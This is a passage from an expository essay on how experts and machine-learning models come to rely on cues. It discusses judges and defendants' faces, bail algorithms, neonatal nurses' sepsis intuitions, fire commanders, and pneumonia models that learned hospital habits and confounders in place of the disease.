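They also asked 15 people from a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. The practitioners mentioned criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and judges' failure to appreciate the circumstances behind a criminal record. Race was the only aspect of defendants' appearance they mentioned. After looking at pairs of real mug shots and guessing which person the judge had jailed, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but they named other features more often.

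The practitioners' guesses were much better than those of ordinary people, and about as closely related to the judges' decisions as the algorithm's predictions were. The guesses and the algorithm together predicted the decisions about twice as well as either did alone, so the practitioners and the algorithm seemed to be using largely different information. This result is fragile because it rests on only 360 guesses from 15 people. But it suggests that practitioners had tacit knowledge of which faces judges tend to jail, and that most of this knowledge was not about grooming or heavy faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan did not ask the judges the same questions, so judges may have known more about the two features than the practitioners did.

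### Whether the judges were making a mistake

A cue that affects judges' decisions could still be a good one. Judges might treat a scruffy appearance as a sign of a chaotic life and correctly expect such defendants to get into trouble again. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this kind of explanation by comparing how strongly judges responded to faces with how strongly faces correlated with later arrests.

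Judges jailed defendants whose face score (the chance of detention predicted from the photograph) was 10 points higher about 7 percentage points more often. They jailed those whose predicted risk of rearrest was 10 points higher about 6.1 percentage points more often. If judges responded to the face only as a sign of risk, a face score 10 points higher would have to correspond to a rearrest risk about 11.4 points higher (10 × 6.96 / 6.10). Among released defendants, it corresponded to a risk only about 6.1 points higher.

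The selective labels problem arises here too, because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have followed the same pattern if released. For the face to be as good a sign of risk as judges' behaviour implies, its link with rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones. Jailed defendants with the highest face scores would then be 59 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than those with the lowest. That is hard to believe, since the difference between people arrested for felonies and for lesser crimes was only 7.8 points.

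Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors, and their calculation supports a fairly modest version of that claim. Faces did predict rearrest among released defendants, but judges reacted to them nearly twice as strongly as this link would justify. This overreaction is more like the physicians' excessive reliance on chest pain than the psychologists' belief in odd eyes, which predicted nothing. The link between faces and rearrest may itself be partly false, because police decide whom to arrest and may react to the same faces.

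The calculation also doesn't rule out some innocent explanations. It covers the face score as a whole, so it doesn't show whether grooming or a heavy face predicts rearrest. It measures rearrest but not failure to appear, which judges also have to consider. And the study counted defendants as released only if they went home without paying or paid their bail within three days, so some of those counted as jailed may have been granted bail they couldn't pay. If well-groomed people tend to be richer, grooming would predict release even if judges never looked at the defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the two features still predicted decisions when they adjusted for how poor each defendant looked, but a stranger's impression of a photograph is a rough guide to whether someone can raise bail.

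Another of their arguments for error is that practitioners would have recognised these features if they were well-understood signs of risk. This seems weak, because experts often use good cues that they can't name, and these practitioners could predict judges' decisions from photographs without being able to explain fully how.

A laboratory experiment gives better evidence that appearance itself can influence a decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly varied how well groomed or heavy-faced the people in artificial mug shots looked, and randomly gave each a charge and a criminal record. They then asked participants recruited online to act as judges and choose which of two defendants to jail. Participants more often jailed defendants with serious charges and records, which suggests they took the task seriously. They also more often jailed defendants who looked less well groomed or had less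 heavy faces. Looking less well groomed had the same effect as ranking 4 percentile points higher in rearrest risk, and having a less heavy face had the same effect as ranking 6 points higher.

Since chance determined who looked well groomed, neither wealth nor behaviour in court can explain this result. But the participants were not judges, nobody went to jail, and each decision was a choice between two photographs. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only an experiment in real courts could settle whether these features cause judges to jail people. They suggest varying the size of the video screens on which some defendants now appear, or how far the screens are from the judge. Someone could also help randomly chosen defendants tidy themselves up before the hearing.

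None of this shows how judges came to respond to faces. The people in the laboratory had no experience as judges and still preferred the same faces, so judges may have brought the preference from ordinary life. Or they may have noticed a real link between faces and rearrest and exaggerated it. Selective feedback could help preserve either habit, because a judge who jails a scruffy defendant never finds out whether he would have behaved well if released. "Overfitting" would be the right word only if judges had learned the cue from chance patterns in their own past cases, and there is no evidence that they did.

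Now that the cue has been put into words, a court could test it. Ludwig and Mullainathan did not try telling judges about the two features, so it is unknown whether doing so would change their decisions.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Many American states now use algorithms to predict whether defendants will commit misconduct before trial. Judges see the prediction but can overrule it, so they can still act on whatever they notice in court.

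Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. Their data came from one American city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They developed methods to account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. This is what one would expect if judges were mostly responding to noise, as Kleinberg and colleagues had found in New York.

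The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. Some judges can evidently recognise a real exception, such as Meehl's professor with the broken leg. Banning all overrides would lose these judges' better decisions, but letting every judge override leads to many more bad decisions than good ones.

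The 90% and Rambachan's 20% measure different things. Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions no reasonable set of aims could explain. Angelova and colleagues count any judge whose overrides turn out worse than the algorithm's recommendations, which is a much easier test to fail.

Judges may also follow or overrule an algorithm for reasons unrelated to prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon after the election. They were probably more worried about being blamed for a release, rather than briefly better at reading defendants.

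Fear of blame could also explain a result in Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. In *Who decides?*, a discussion of algorithms and bail in Kentucky, McKay (2025) points out that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, but a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can share the blame if the release goes wrong. Some overrides may therefore reflect fear of blame more than the cues a judge trusts.

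The algorithms courts use may also be worse than the ones researchers build. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing people and algorithms when past decisions leave some outcomes unknown. Ben-Michael's team applied these methods to a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and automatically following it would have produced less accurate decisions than the judge's own.

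## Nurses whose unexplained alarm proved sound

Most bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it did, but about one in ten did better, apparently because they noticed something it had missed. Nurses who look after premature and sick newborn babies are the best-known professionals with this kind of ability. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first couldn't say.

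The danger was sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection can make its organs fail. *Impact of Physician Characteristics on Late-Onset Sepsis (LOS) Evaluation in the NICU* reports that 2% to 5% of babies admitted to neonatal intensive care develop it more than three days after birth, as do up to 30% of those with very low birth weight. The signs include pauses in breathing, lethargy, trouble feeding and an unstable temperature. They can be subtle, and sick babies often show them for other reasons. A laboratory has to grow bacteria from a blood sample to confirm an infection in the blood, and the baby may need treatment before the result is ready.

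### Interviews about particular babies

For the nurse study, published in 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding out which cues experts respond to. The interviewer asks experts what happened in a particular case, rather than asking them to explain their judgements, and infers the cues from their answers. According to Kahneman and Klein, the interviews revealed various cues and patterns, including some not yet described in the nursing or medical literature.

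A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, Klein gave the example of irritability, which tends to increase in adults with an infection but decrease in premature babies. An experienced nurse will worry if a baby who always cries when lifted to be weighed stops doing so, while a nurse who had learned her cues on an adult ward might find the silence reassuring.

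*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes the interviews in more detail. The study concerned a different illness, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. The interviewer asked each of 19 nurses to recall a baby she had correctly suspected of having it. Together they drew a timeline of the case and marked each point at which the nurse's view of the baby had changed. The interviewer then asked what the nurse had noticed, suspected and done at each point. Afterwards the interviewer asked about a baby the nurse had wrongly suspected and one whose illness she had missed. The researchers sorted the resulting 117 changes of view by how worried the nurse had been and counted the cues she mentioned at each level of worry.

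Nursing textbooks mostly listed the signs of the disease without showing which came early and which came late. Militello put them in order. An experienced nurse who noticed one or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, would start looking for others. If she found at least two, together with signs of infection such as a change in the baby's colour or activity, she would usually call a doctor or a senior nurse. A hard or discoloured belly meant the baby needed attention at once.

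Much of what the nurses knew could therefore be written on a single page, though one of the signs on Militello's list is the "look of the baby". To her surprise, the five less experienced nurses assessed babies in much the same way as the 14 whom managers had nominated as experts. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn to do this. Five nurses are also too few to show a difference unless it is large.

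In a follow-up published in 1991, before the main study, Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the sepsis cues with nurses from another hospital. They then wrote a training programme for new neonatal nurses, which Kahneman and Klein say has spread widely through the profession. In *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* (2016), Patterson, Militello and colleagues used the same kind of interview to design exercises in recognising sepsis. Trainee doctors now work shorter hours, so they see fewer critically ill patients from whom to learn the signs.

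### Remembered successes

Interviewing a nurse about a correct suspicion can't show how often her suspicions are correct. Suppose 40 of 1,000 babies develop sepsis, and a nurse with no skill raises the alarm for half of the babies at random. She will flag about 20 infected babies and about 480 healthy ones. Now suppose a skilled nurse flags 36 infected babies and 96 healthy ones. Both nurses can truthfully tell an interviewer about a baby whose infection they suspected before anyone else did.

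Militello asked the nurses about mistakes, which makes her list of cues more trustworthy. But each nurse chose which mistakes to describe, so the interviews don't show how many false alarms there were for each correct alarm.

The agreement of nurses at a second hospital is also weaker evidence than it seems. It suggests that the cues were not peculiar to one ward, but experts can agree on a wrong cue, as when 91% of the Chapmans' clinicians agreed that odd eyes were a sign of suspiciousness. The original plan also relied on nurses' opinions. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers would ask experienced and novice nurses whether the resulting profile of nurses' decisions was valid. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non-Technical Skills*, a systematic review, found 11 papers in which senior nurses described relying on intuition or on "knowing the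 patient" when someone's condition worsened. These papers show that nurses trust such feelings, but not whether the feelings are accurate.

Still, there are good reasons to trust the neonatal nurses more than the clinicians who interpreted drawings. A blood culture gives a fairly clear answer within days, and the baby stays on the ward, so a nurse who misses an infection will usually find out. An emergency physician, by contrast, may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. Neonatal nurses therefore come much closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. They probably learned real cues, but we can't infer from this how accurate their alarms were.

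### Gut feelings written down in advance

To measure accuracy, researchers have to record every judgement before anyone knows the outcome. They usually report sensitivity, the share of patients with the illness for whom the clinician raised the alarm, and specificity, the share of patients without it for whom she did not.

The closest test of intensive care nurses is *How good is our diagnostic intuition?* (Hoops, Fackler and colleagues, 2020). When staff in an American children's intensive care unit ordered a blood culture, the researchers asked the nurses and doctors to predict whether it would be positive. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019) asked doctors at a children's emergency department in Riga whether they had an intuitive feeling that a feverish child was seriously ill. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious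 infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) asked doctors in Belgium, mostly outside hospitals, a similar question about 3,890 children. Their most interesting result concerns the 3,369 children whose illness did not seem serious on examination.

| | Who judged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoops and colleagues | Intensive care nurses | 90% (9 of 10) | 61% (45 of 74) | 24% (9 of 38) |
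| Urbane and colleagues | Emergency doctors | 50% (23 of 46) | 84% (97 of 116) | 55% (23 of 42) |
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | Doctors in primary care, for children who did not seem seriously ill | 33% (2 of 6) | 98.7% (3,319 of 3,363) | 4% (2 of 46) |

The last column mostly reflects how common serious infection was in each group. The Belgian doctors had 22 false alarms for every correct one, yet their alarms were the most informative of the three groups'. They had a gut feeling about 33% of the children who turned out to be seriously ill and only 1.3% of the others, a ratio of about 25. The ratio was about 3 for the doctors in Riga and a little over 2 for the nurses. But the Belgian figure is based on just six seriously ill children, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

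The nurses caught nearly all the infections, but three quarters of their alarms were false. That many false alarms may be acceptable when a missed infection can kill, though they expose children to unnecessary antibiotics and longer hospital stays. The doctors on the unit did about as well as the nurses, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant.

These predictions rested partly on test results. Hoops and colleagues assumed that everyone had seen the child's recent laboratory results, and staff were much more likely to predict an infection when a blood test for inflammation was abnormal. The study included only children for whom someone had already ordered a culture, so it excluded infections that nobody suspected. The neonatal nurses supposedly spotted infections at an earlier stage, and the study's figures do not measure that ability.

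The Riga doctors' gut feeling that something was wrong may have added little to what they could already see. In 21 of the 23 cases where that feeling was right, they had also recorded a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath. Their feeling that a child was fine was more useful. Of the 46 children they felt this about, only two had a serious bacterial infection, compared with 28% of all the children in the study.

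The largest study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), is also the least encouraging. It covered 8,377 children with coughs seen by family doctors and nurses in England, who reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. They prescribed antibiotics more often to the children who gave them this feeling and referred more of them to hospital. But after Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the children, a gut feeling did not predict which children would be admitted to hospital in the next 30 days or come back with worse symptoms.

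One explanation is that the gut feeling mostly duplicated what the clinician had just recorded, since its strongest trigger was a crackling sound in the chest, an ordinary examination finding. Some correct alarms may also have looked false because the treatment worked. The English clinicians seem to have used the term more loosely too, since the Belgian doctors reported a gut feeling about only 3% of children. Gut feeling therefore seems most informative when it is rare and conflicts with the examination.

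Experience had no consistent effect. Each additional year of experience made the Belgian doctors slightly less likely to report a gut feeling separate from their assessment, and senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate. In England, more experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often. In Riga, fully qualified paediatricians raised fewer false alarms than trainees but also missed more of the infections.

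Van den Bruel and colleagues also identified triggers for doctors' gut feelings. Apart from a history of convulsions, which was rare, the strongest was a parent saying that the illness was different from any the child had had before. This is a sensible cue, because a parent knows what is normal for the child. But it relies on the parent's judgement, and *Physicians' appraisal of parental concerns* found that how doctors interpret a parent's worry depends partly on how tired the doctors are. Together, the triggers explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so much of what the doctors were responding to remains unknown.

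### Fire commanders and the first workable plan

The interview method used with the nurses came from research on how fire commanders make decisions. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about a difficult fire each had commanded. The researchers had expected a commander under pressure to narrow his choice to two options and compare them. But at 156 points where a commander could have acted differently, they found signs of such a comparison less than 12% of the time. In over 80% of cases, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it.

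Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. Suppose a commander recognises a bedroom fire and thinks of sending a crew up the main staircase. He imagines them climbing it and realises that smoke will soon fill the stairs, so he decides to use a ladder. He considers the ladder only after rejecting the staircase, so he never compares the two. If the staircase had seemed safe, he would have used it without looking for anything better.

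The evidence comes from the commanders' memories, often of events several months old. The researchers had to judge for themselves where the decision points were, because the commanders rarely thought of themselves as choosing between alternatives. To avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear, the researchers first probed for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for other explanations only when they found none. The results are good evidence that commanders seldom compare options, but they don't show that the commanders chose well, because nobody measured how the fires would have gone under another plan.

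Recognition works the same way whether the cue is good or bad. An investigator who looked at deep char and immediately "saw" where a fire had started may have been doing just what the commander does. But the commander gets feedback that the investigator doesn't, because the investigator names an origin in a cold building, where nothing will happen to contradict him. If the commander misjudges where the fire is, the smoke doesn't change when water goes in, or flames appear at a window where he didn't expect them. He finds out within minutes, while he can still connect the result to what he saw, and he usually has to change his plan.

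The commander's feedback is imperfect. Some fires would have burned out whatever he did, and if he pulls his crew out of a house that would have stayed standing, he may never learn that he was too cautious, but if he underestimates the danger, the mistake is hard to miss.

People with long experience of the same thing can also learn different cues. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, discusses an experiment in which professional burglars and police officers judged which houses were worth burgling. Both groups tended to base their decision on a single cue, but the burglars used whether there was an alarm and the police used whether the ground-floor doors and windows gave easy access. This is possibly because burglars learn from the houses they reject as well as those they enter, while police officers are called only to houses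 that someone has chosen to burgle.

### When giving reasons does harm

If this kind of intuition can be accurate, making experts justify it might make it less accurate. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Wilson and Schooler thought that these students had come up with reasons that were easy to put into words, then changed their minds to match those reasons.

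A related effect, verbal overshadowing, concerns memory. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who did were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up later. In 2014 some thirty laboratories repeated the experiment and confirmed the effect, but found that it was smaller and depended on when people described the face. Those who did so straight after the film were 4 points less likely to recognise the robber, while those who did so 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, were 16 points less likely.

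Neither experiment involved professional judgement. The students were not expert tasters, and a preference for one jam over another can't be wrong in the way a diagnosis can. The experiment with photographs of skin conditions is closer to medical practice, and experienced doctors also did worse when they read a list of features before seeing the picture.

In *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, the psychiatrist Luchins (2012) argues much more broadly that medical skill depends on knowledge that doctors can acquire only through experience and that can't be reduced to explicit rules. His best evidence comes from experiments with artificial grammars, in which people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They learn to tell correct strings from incorrect ones without being able to say what the rules are. When the rules are complicated, trying to work them out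 early on can make people worse at the task. After long practice, people can state some of the rules, but newcomers who use those rules do worse than the people who wrote them down.

This supports the view that something is lost when experts write down what they know, but it doesn't show that what remains is useless. Looking for rules helps when a grammar has only a few obvious ones. A sick baby's symptoms are presumably more like a complicated grammar, but Militello still got a usable sequence of warning signs from her interviews.

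Another of Luchins's examples seems to count against him. When Green and Mehr tried to improve decisions about heart patients in Michigan, they gave trainee doctors a card with probabilities and a pocket calculator, then took both away. The doctors' decisions improved once they had heard about the card, before they received it, and stayed better after it was gone. Luchins concludes that they had learned which cues to look at and did not need the mathematics. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. But if Luchins is right, the doctors improved because someone had worked out from past cases which cues mattered and told them.

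He also notes that none of America's 17 most admired hospitals appeared on a list of the 405 that best followed clinical protocols. This is weak evidence, because he treats a hospital's reputation as proof of good care.

### Testing the cues afterwards

Asking an expert to give reasons before she decides changes the decision. She may give more weight to whatever is easy to say and less to how the baby looks. The experiments on jam, faces and skin conditions are evidence against this practice, at least where the judgement depends on perception. That objection doesn't apply to letting her decide as she normally would, recording her decision, and checking later which cues influenced it and whether those cues predicted the outcome, because none of this interferes with her judgement.

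In the Belgian study, such a check found that diarrhoea made doctors less likely to have a gut feeling that something was wrong, although it can be an early sign of sepsis. A high temperature had no detectable influence on the feeling, although about one in 20 children who come to primary care with a temperature of 40 °C has a serious infection. Van den Bruel and colleagues note that the doctors may already have taken diarrhoea into account in their formal assessment. They also think temperature may have had an influence that the analysis missed, because it tended to occur with other triggers, especially a worried parent. If neither explanation is right, the doctors were intuitively neglecting temperature and misreading diarrhoea, and they would have been unlikely to discover this by thinking about their reasons.

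Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that combines intuition with tested cues. It treats a serious infection as unlikely if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong, the child is not short of breath, the temperature is no higher than 39.5 °C, and the child is not a toddler aged 12 to 30 months with diarrhoea. The doctor doesn't have to explain the gut feeling for it to count. The rule's sensitivity is 97% and its specificity is 87%. If five of every 1,000 children seen have a serious infection, it will identify nearly all of them and also flag about 130 of the others. It is therefore much more useful for ruling out serious infection than for deciding whom to send to hospital.

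The signs that neonatal nurses described in the interviews could be used in a similar test of their judgement. On every shift, nurses would have to note whether each baby worried them and which of the signs it showed, before any culture result came back. The list of signs would need to be short. Bang and colleagues (2005) cite a study sponsored by the World Health Organization in which clinical signs helped predict serious bacterial infections in babies up to 90 days old, but the resulting checklist was too cumbersome to use.

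## Pneumonia models that learned hospital habits instead of the disease

Researchers have to interview a nurse or record her judgements to learn which signs alarm her. A computer model stores its rule as numbers, which people can read directly if the model is simple enough. In the 1990s, one such model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Doctors considered asthma a serious danger to these patients, so a hospital that followed the model might have sent some of them home, where they could have died.

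### Asthma and the risk of death

The model came from a large American project on whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Patients at high risk of death need a hospital bed, but the others are safer at home, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through many adjustable weights. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC (the ranking measure used for the bail models, on which guessing scores 0.5) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum.

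A less accurate model expressed what it had learned as readable rules, including the rule about asthma. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Because doctors consider asthma so dangerous, hospitals had probably admitted patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

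Suppose pneumonia kills 11% of patients without asthma. It would kill 20% of patients with asthma under ordinary care, but hospitals give all of them intensive care, which cuts the figure to 6%. A model trained on the records will correctly learn that 6% of patients with asthma die and will rate them as at lower risk than the rest. If a hospital then sends them home, 20% or more will die.

This is a treatment effect, like the mentoring that made a manager's hiring decisions look good. It isn't overfitting, because the pattern would hold in new patients as long as hospitals kept treating asthma the same way, so testing the model on them would have confirmed the rule. The model correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care.

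The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They worried more about patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one could have seen this by looking at its weights. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could correct this by changing a single weight.

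Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a method that was both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died, and described each by 46 features. The model adds up a separate score for each feature:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that can take any shape and be viewed as a graph. The model also included ten scores for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which made 56 graphs in all. If the baseline risk is 10%, a feature that adds one point raises it to about 23%. On 4,352 patients held out of training, the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 to 0.849 for two methods whose workings are hard to interpret.

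The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for a certain blood test, presumably because doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy. If so, the model was using the doctors' judgement as a cue.

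Deleting the asthma graph, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, would repair the model. But the data can't show how far to raise the risk, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without special care. The repaired model would probably also score slightly worse on the old records, where patients with asthma did survive more often, so the decision to repair it has to rest on medical knowledge. None of the 46 features recorded whether a patient had gone to intensive care, so the researchers could not have found the explanation in the data.

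Someone checking a model by reading it notices the asthma graph because it contradicts what doctors believe, but a false cue that doctors also believe in would look sensible. If clinicians in the 1960s had read a model that linked odd eyes to suspiciousness, most would have approved. Large models are also hard to check this way. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 graphs, too many to go through, so for each of three patients Caruana and colleagues looked only at the six graphs that added most to the patient's risk.

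The age graph shows overfitting in the strict sense. Risk appears to fall after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the tiny number of patients that old. Risk also jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that the first jump may reflect changes at retirement, and that doctors may, perhaps unconsciously, treat people over 85 differently, though the evidence for the second jump is weaker. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. A readable model can therefore reveal doctors' habits as well as its own errors. He adds that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which only needs to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get.

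### X-rays that revealed the hospital

A list of 46 named features is much easier to check than an image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to recognise signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

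The two training hospitals differed enormously in how common pneumonia was. It appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of those from NIH. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others from NIH. Suppose someone ignores the patient's lungs and simply rates every Mount Sinai image as riskier. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, this rule puts them in the right order 73% of the time. It ties another 25% of the time, and a tie counts as half:

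0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this rule after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and it scored 0.861.

The network could use the difference only if an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues tested this by training another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided images from NIH into 49 squares, about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment or image compression, which a radiologist would hardly notice, may have left traces throughout the image.

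This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network had used it. Zech and colleagues tested that by building five training sets of the same size, all with pneumonia in 5% of images overall, and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. These are the AUCs of the resulting networks:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | New images from the same hospitals | Images from Indiana |
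|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, the network did equally well on images from its training hospitals and on images from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from its training hospitals, but all four networks that could use this clue did worse on the Indiana images than the one that couldn't. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the individual figures in the last column are rough, but the experiment is strong evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital as a cue.

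Despite the headline drop from 0.931 to 0.815, the network read X-rays from Indiana about as well as those from the hospitals where it had trained. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, because there it could not use the hospital to tell one patient from another. It also did better in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, so combining the hospitals may have made the network more useful even though it greatly inflated its test score.

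Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of images, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). A network distinguished the two groups of images without error. The researchers later looked through the images and discovered that those from the emergency department had been stored with black and white reversed.

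Some misleading cues are the same in every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drain into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the drain, so a network may learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients. Testing at other hospitals wouldn't expose this error, because they use drains too.

Once people know about a cue, they can sometimes train a model to ignore it. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) trained a model to ignore the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient. This direction doesn't affect whether someone has pneumonia, but it can indicate that the patient was too ill to stand. Their model did better at outside hospitals than one trained in the ordinary way, although the method only removes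 a cue that someone has already identified.

### Why training favours shortcuts

A model of this kind starts with arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce its errors on the training cases. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the research, stresses that nothing in this procedure specifies how to solve the task. The model can therefore use any cue that reduces its errors.

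Its main example is a model that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 photographs, the waterbirds are on water and the landbirds on land. A model that uses only the background gets 95% right. Water usually fills much of the picture, while a webbed foot is small and often hidden, so learning the background reduces errors sooner. After that, little besides the other 50 photographs trains the model to use the birds themselves, and a large enough model can memorise those 50. It will then classify every training photograph correctly but still label a new photograph of a duck on a lawn as a landbird.

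Memorising the 50 exceptions is overfitting, but relying on water isn't, because most waterbirds outside the training set are also on water. More examples of the same kind wouldn't correct that reliance or the farm lender's trust in truck owners.

Models tend to rely on a shortcut when it is less noisy than the relevant features, though they don't always use the simplest cue. Pneumonia seems to fit this pattern well, because the disease may appear as a faint shadow that radiologists disagree about, while the metal token looks much the same in every image from one hospital.

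Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task. A model for sorting photographs by habitat should use the background and ignore the bird. Similarly, an insurer would want a model that treats asthma as protective.

### Labels that come from experts

A model learns from labelled cases, and the label is often an expert's opinion. In the X-ray study, "pneumonia" meant that a radiologist's report mentioned signs of it. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. When they checked the program on 122 reports, it identified 34 of the 41 that mentioned pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81.

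The labels also differed between hospitals. Mount Sinai's labels counted an image as positive if the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources used stricter criteria. This difference may explain part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%, and so may the severity of illness at Mount Sinai, where many patients were too ill to be moved to the radiology department. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis, so the network may partly have learned which hospital's radiologists, and which labelling program, were more likely to identify pneumonia.

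A model can inherit a false cue in the same way. Suppose radiologists wrongly believe that a harmless mark on the lung is a sign of pneumonia, and they report pneumonia in 30% of patients who have the mark and 10% of those who don't. A model trained on their reports will learn to use the mark. When tested against more of their reports, it will seem more accurate than a model that ignores the mark, even though that other model is better at finding the disease. Testing at another hospital won't reveal the error if radiologists there share the belief. Goldberg quoted a warning about the same problem in formulas that simulate judges with a shared misconception, and a more powerful model will just copy the misconception more exactly.

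Labels based on outcomes avoid this particular problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart attack model learned from test results rather than physicians' opinions of who was ill. But the asthma model also learned from an outcome, whether patients died. Those labels were correct but still misleading, because doctors' decisions had changed who died.

### Medical questions without the picture

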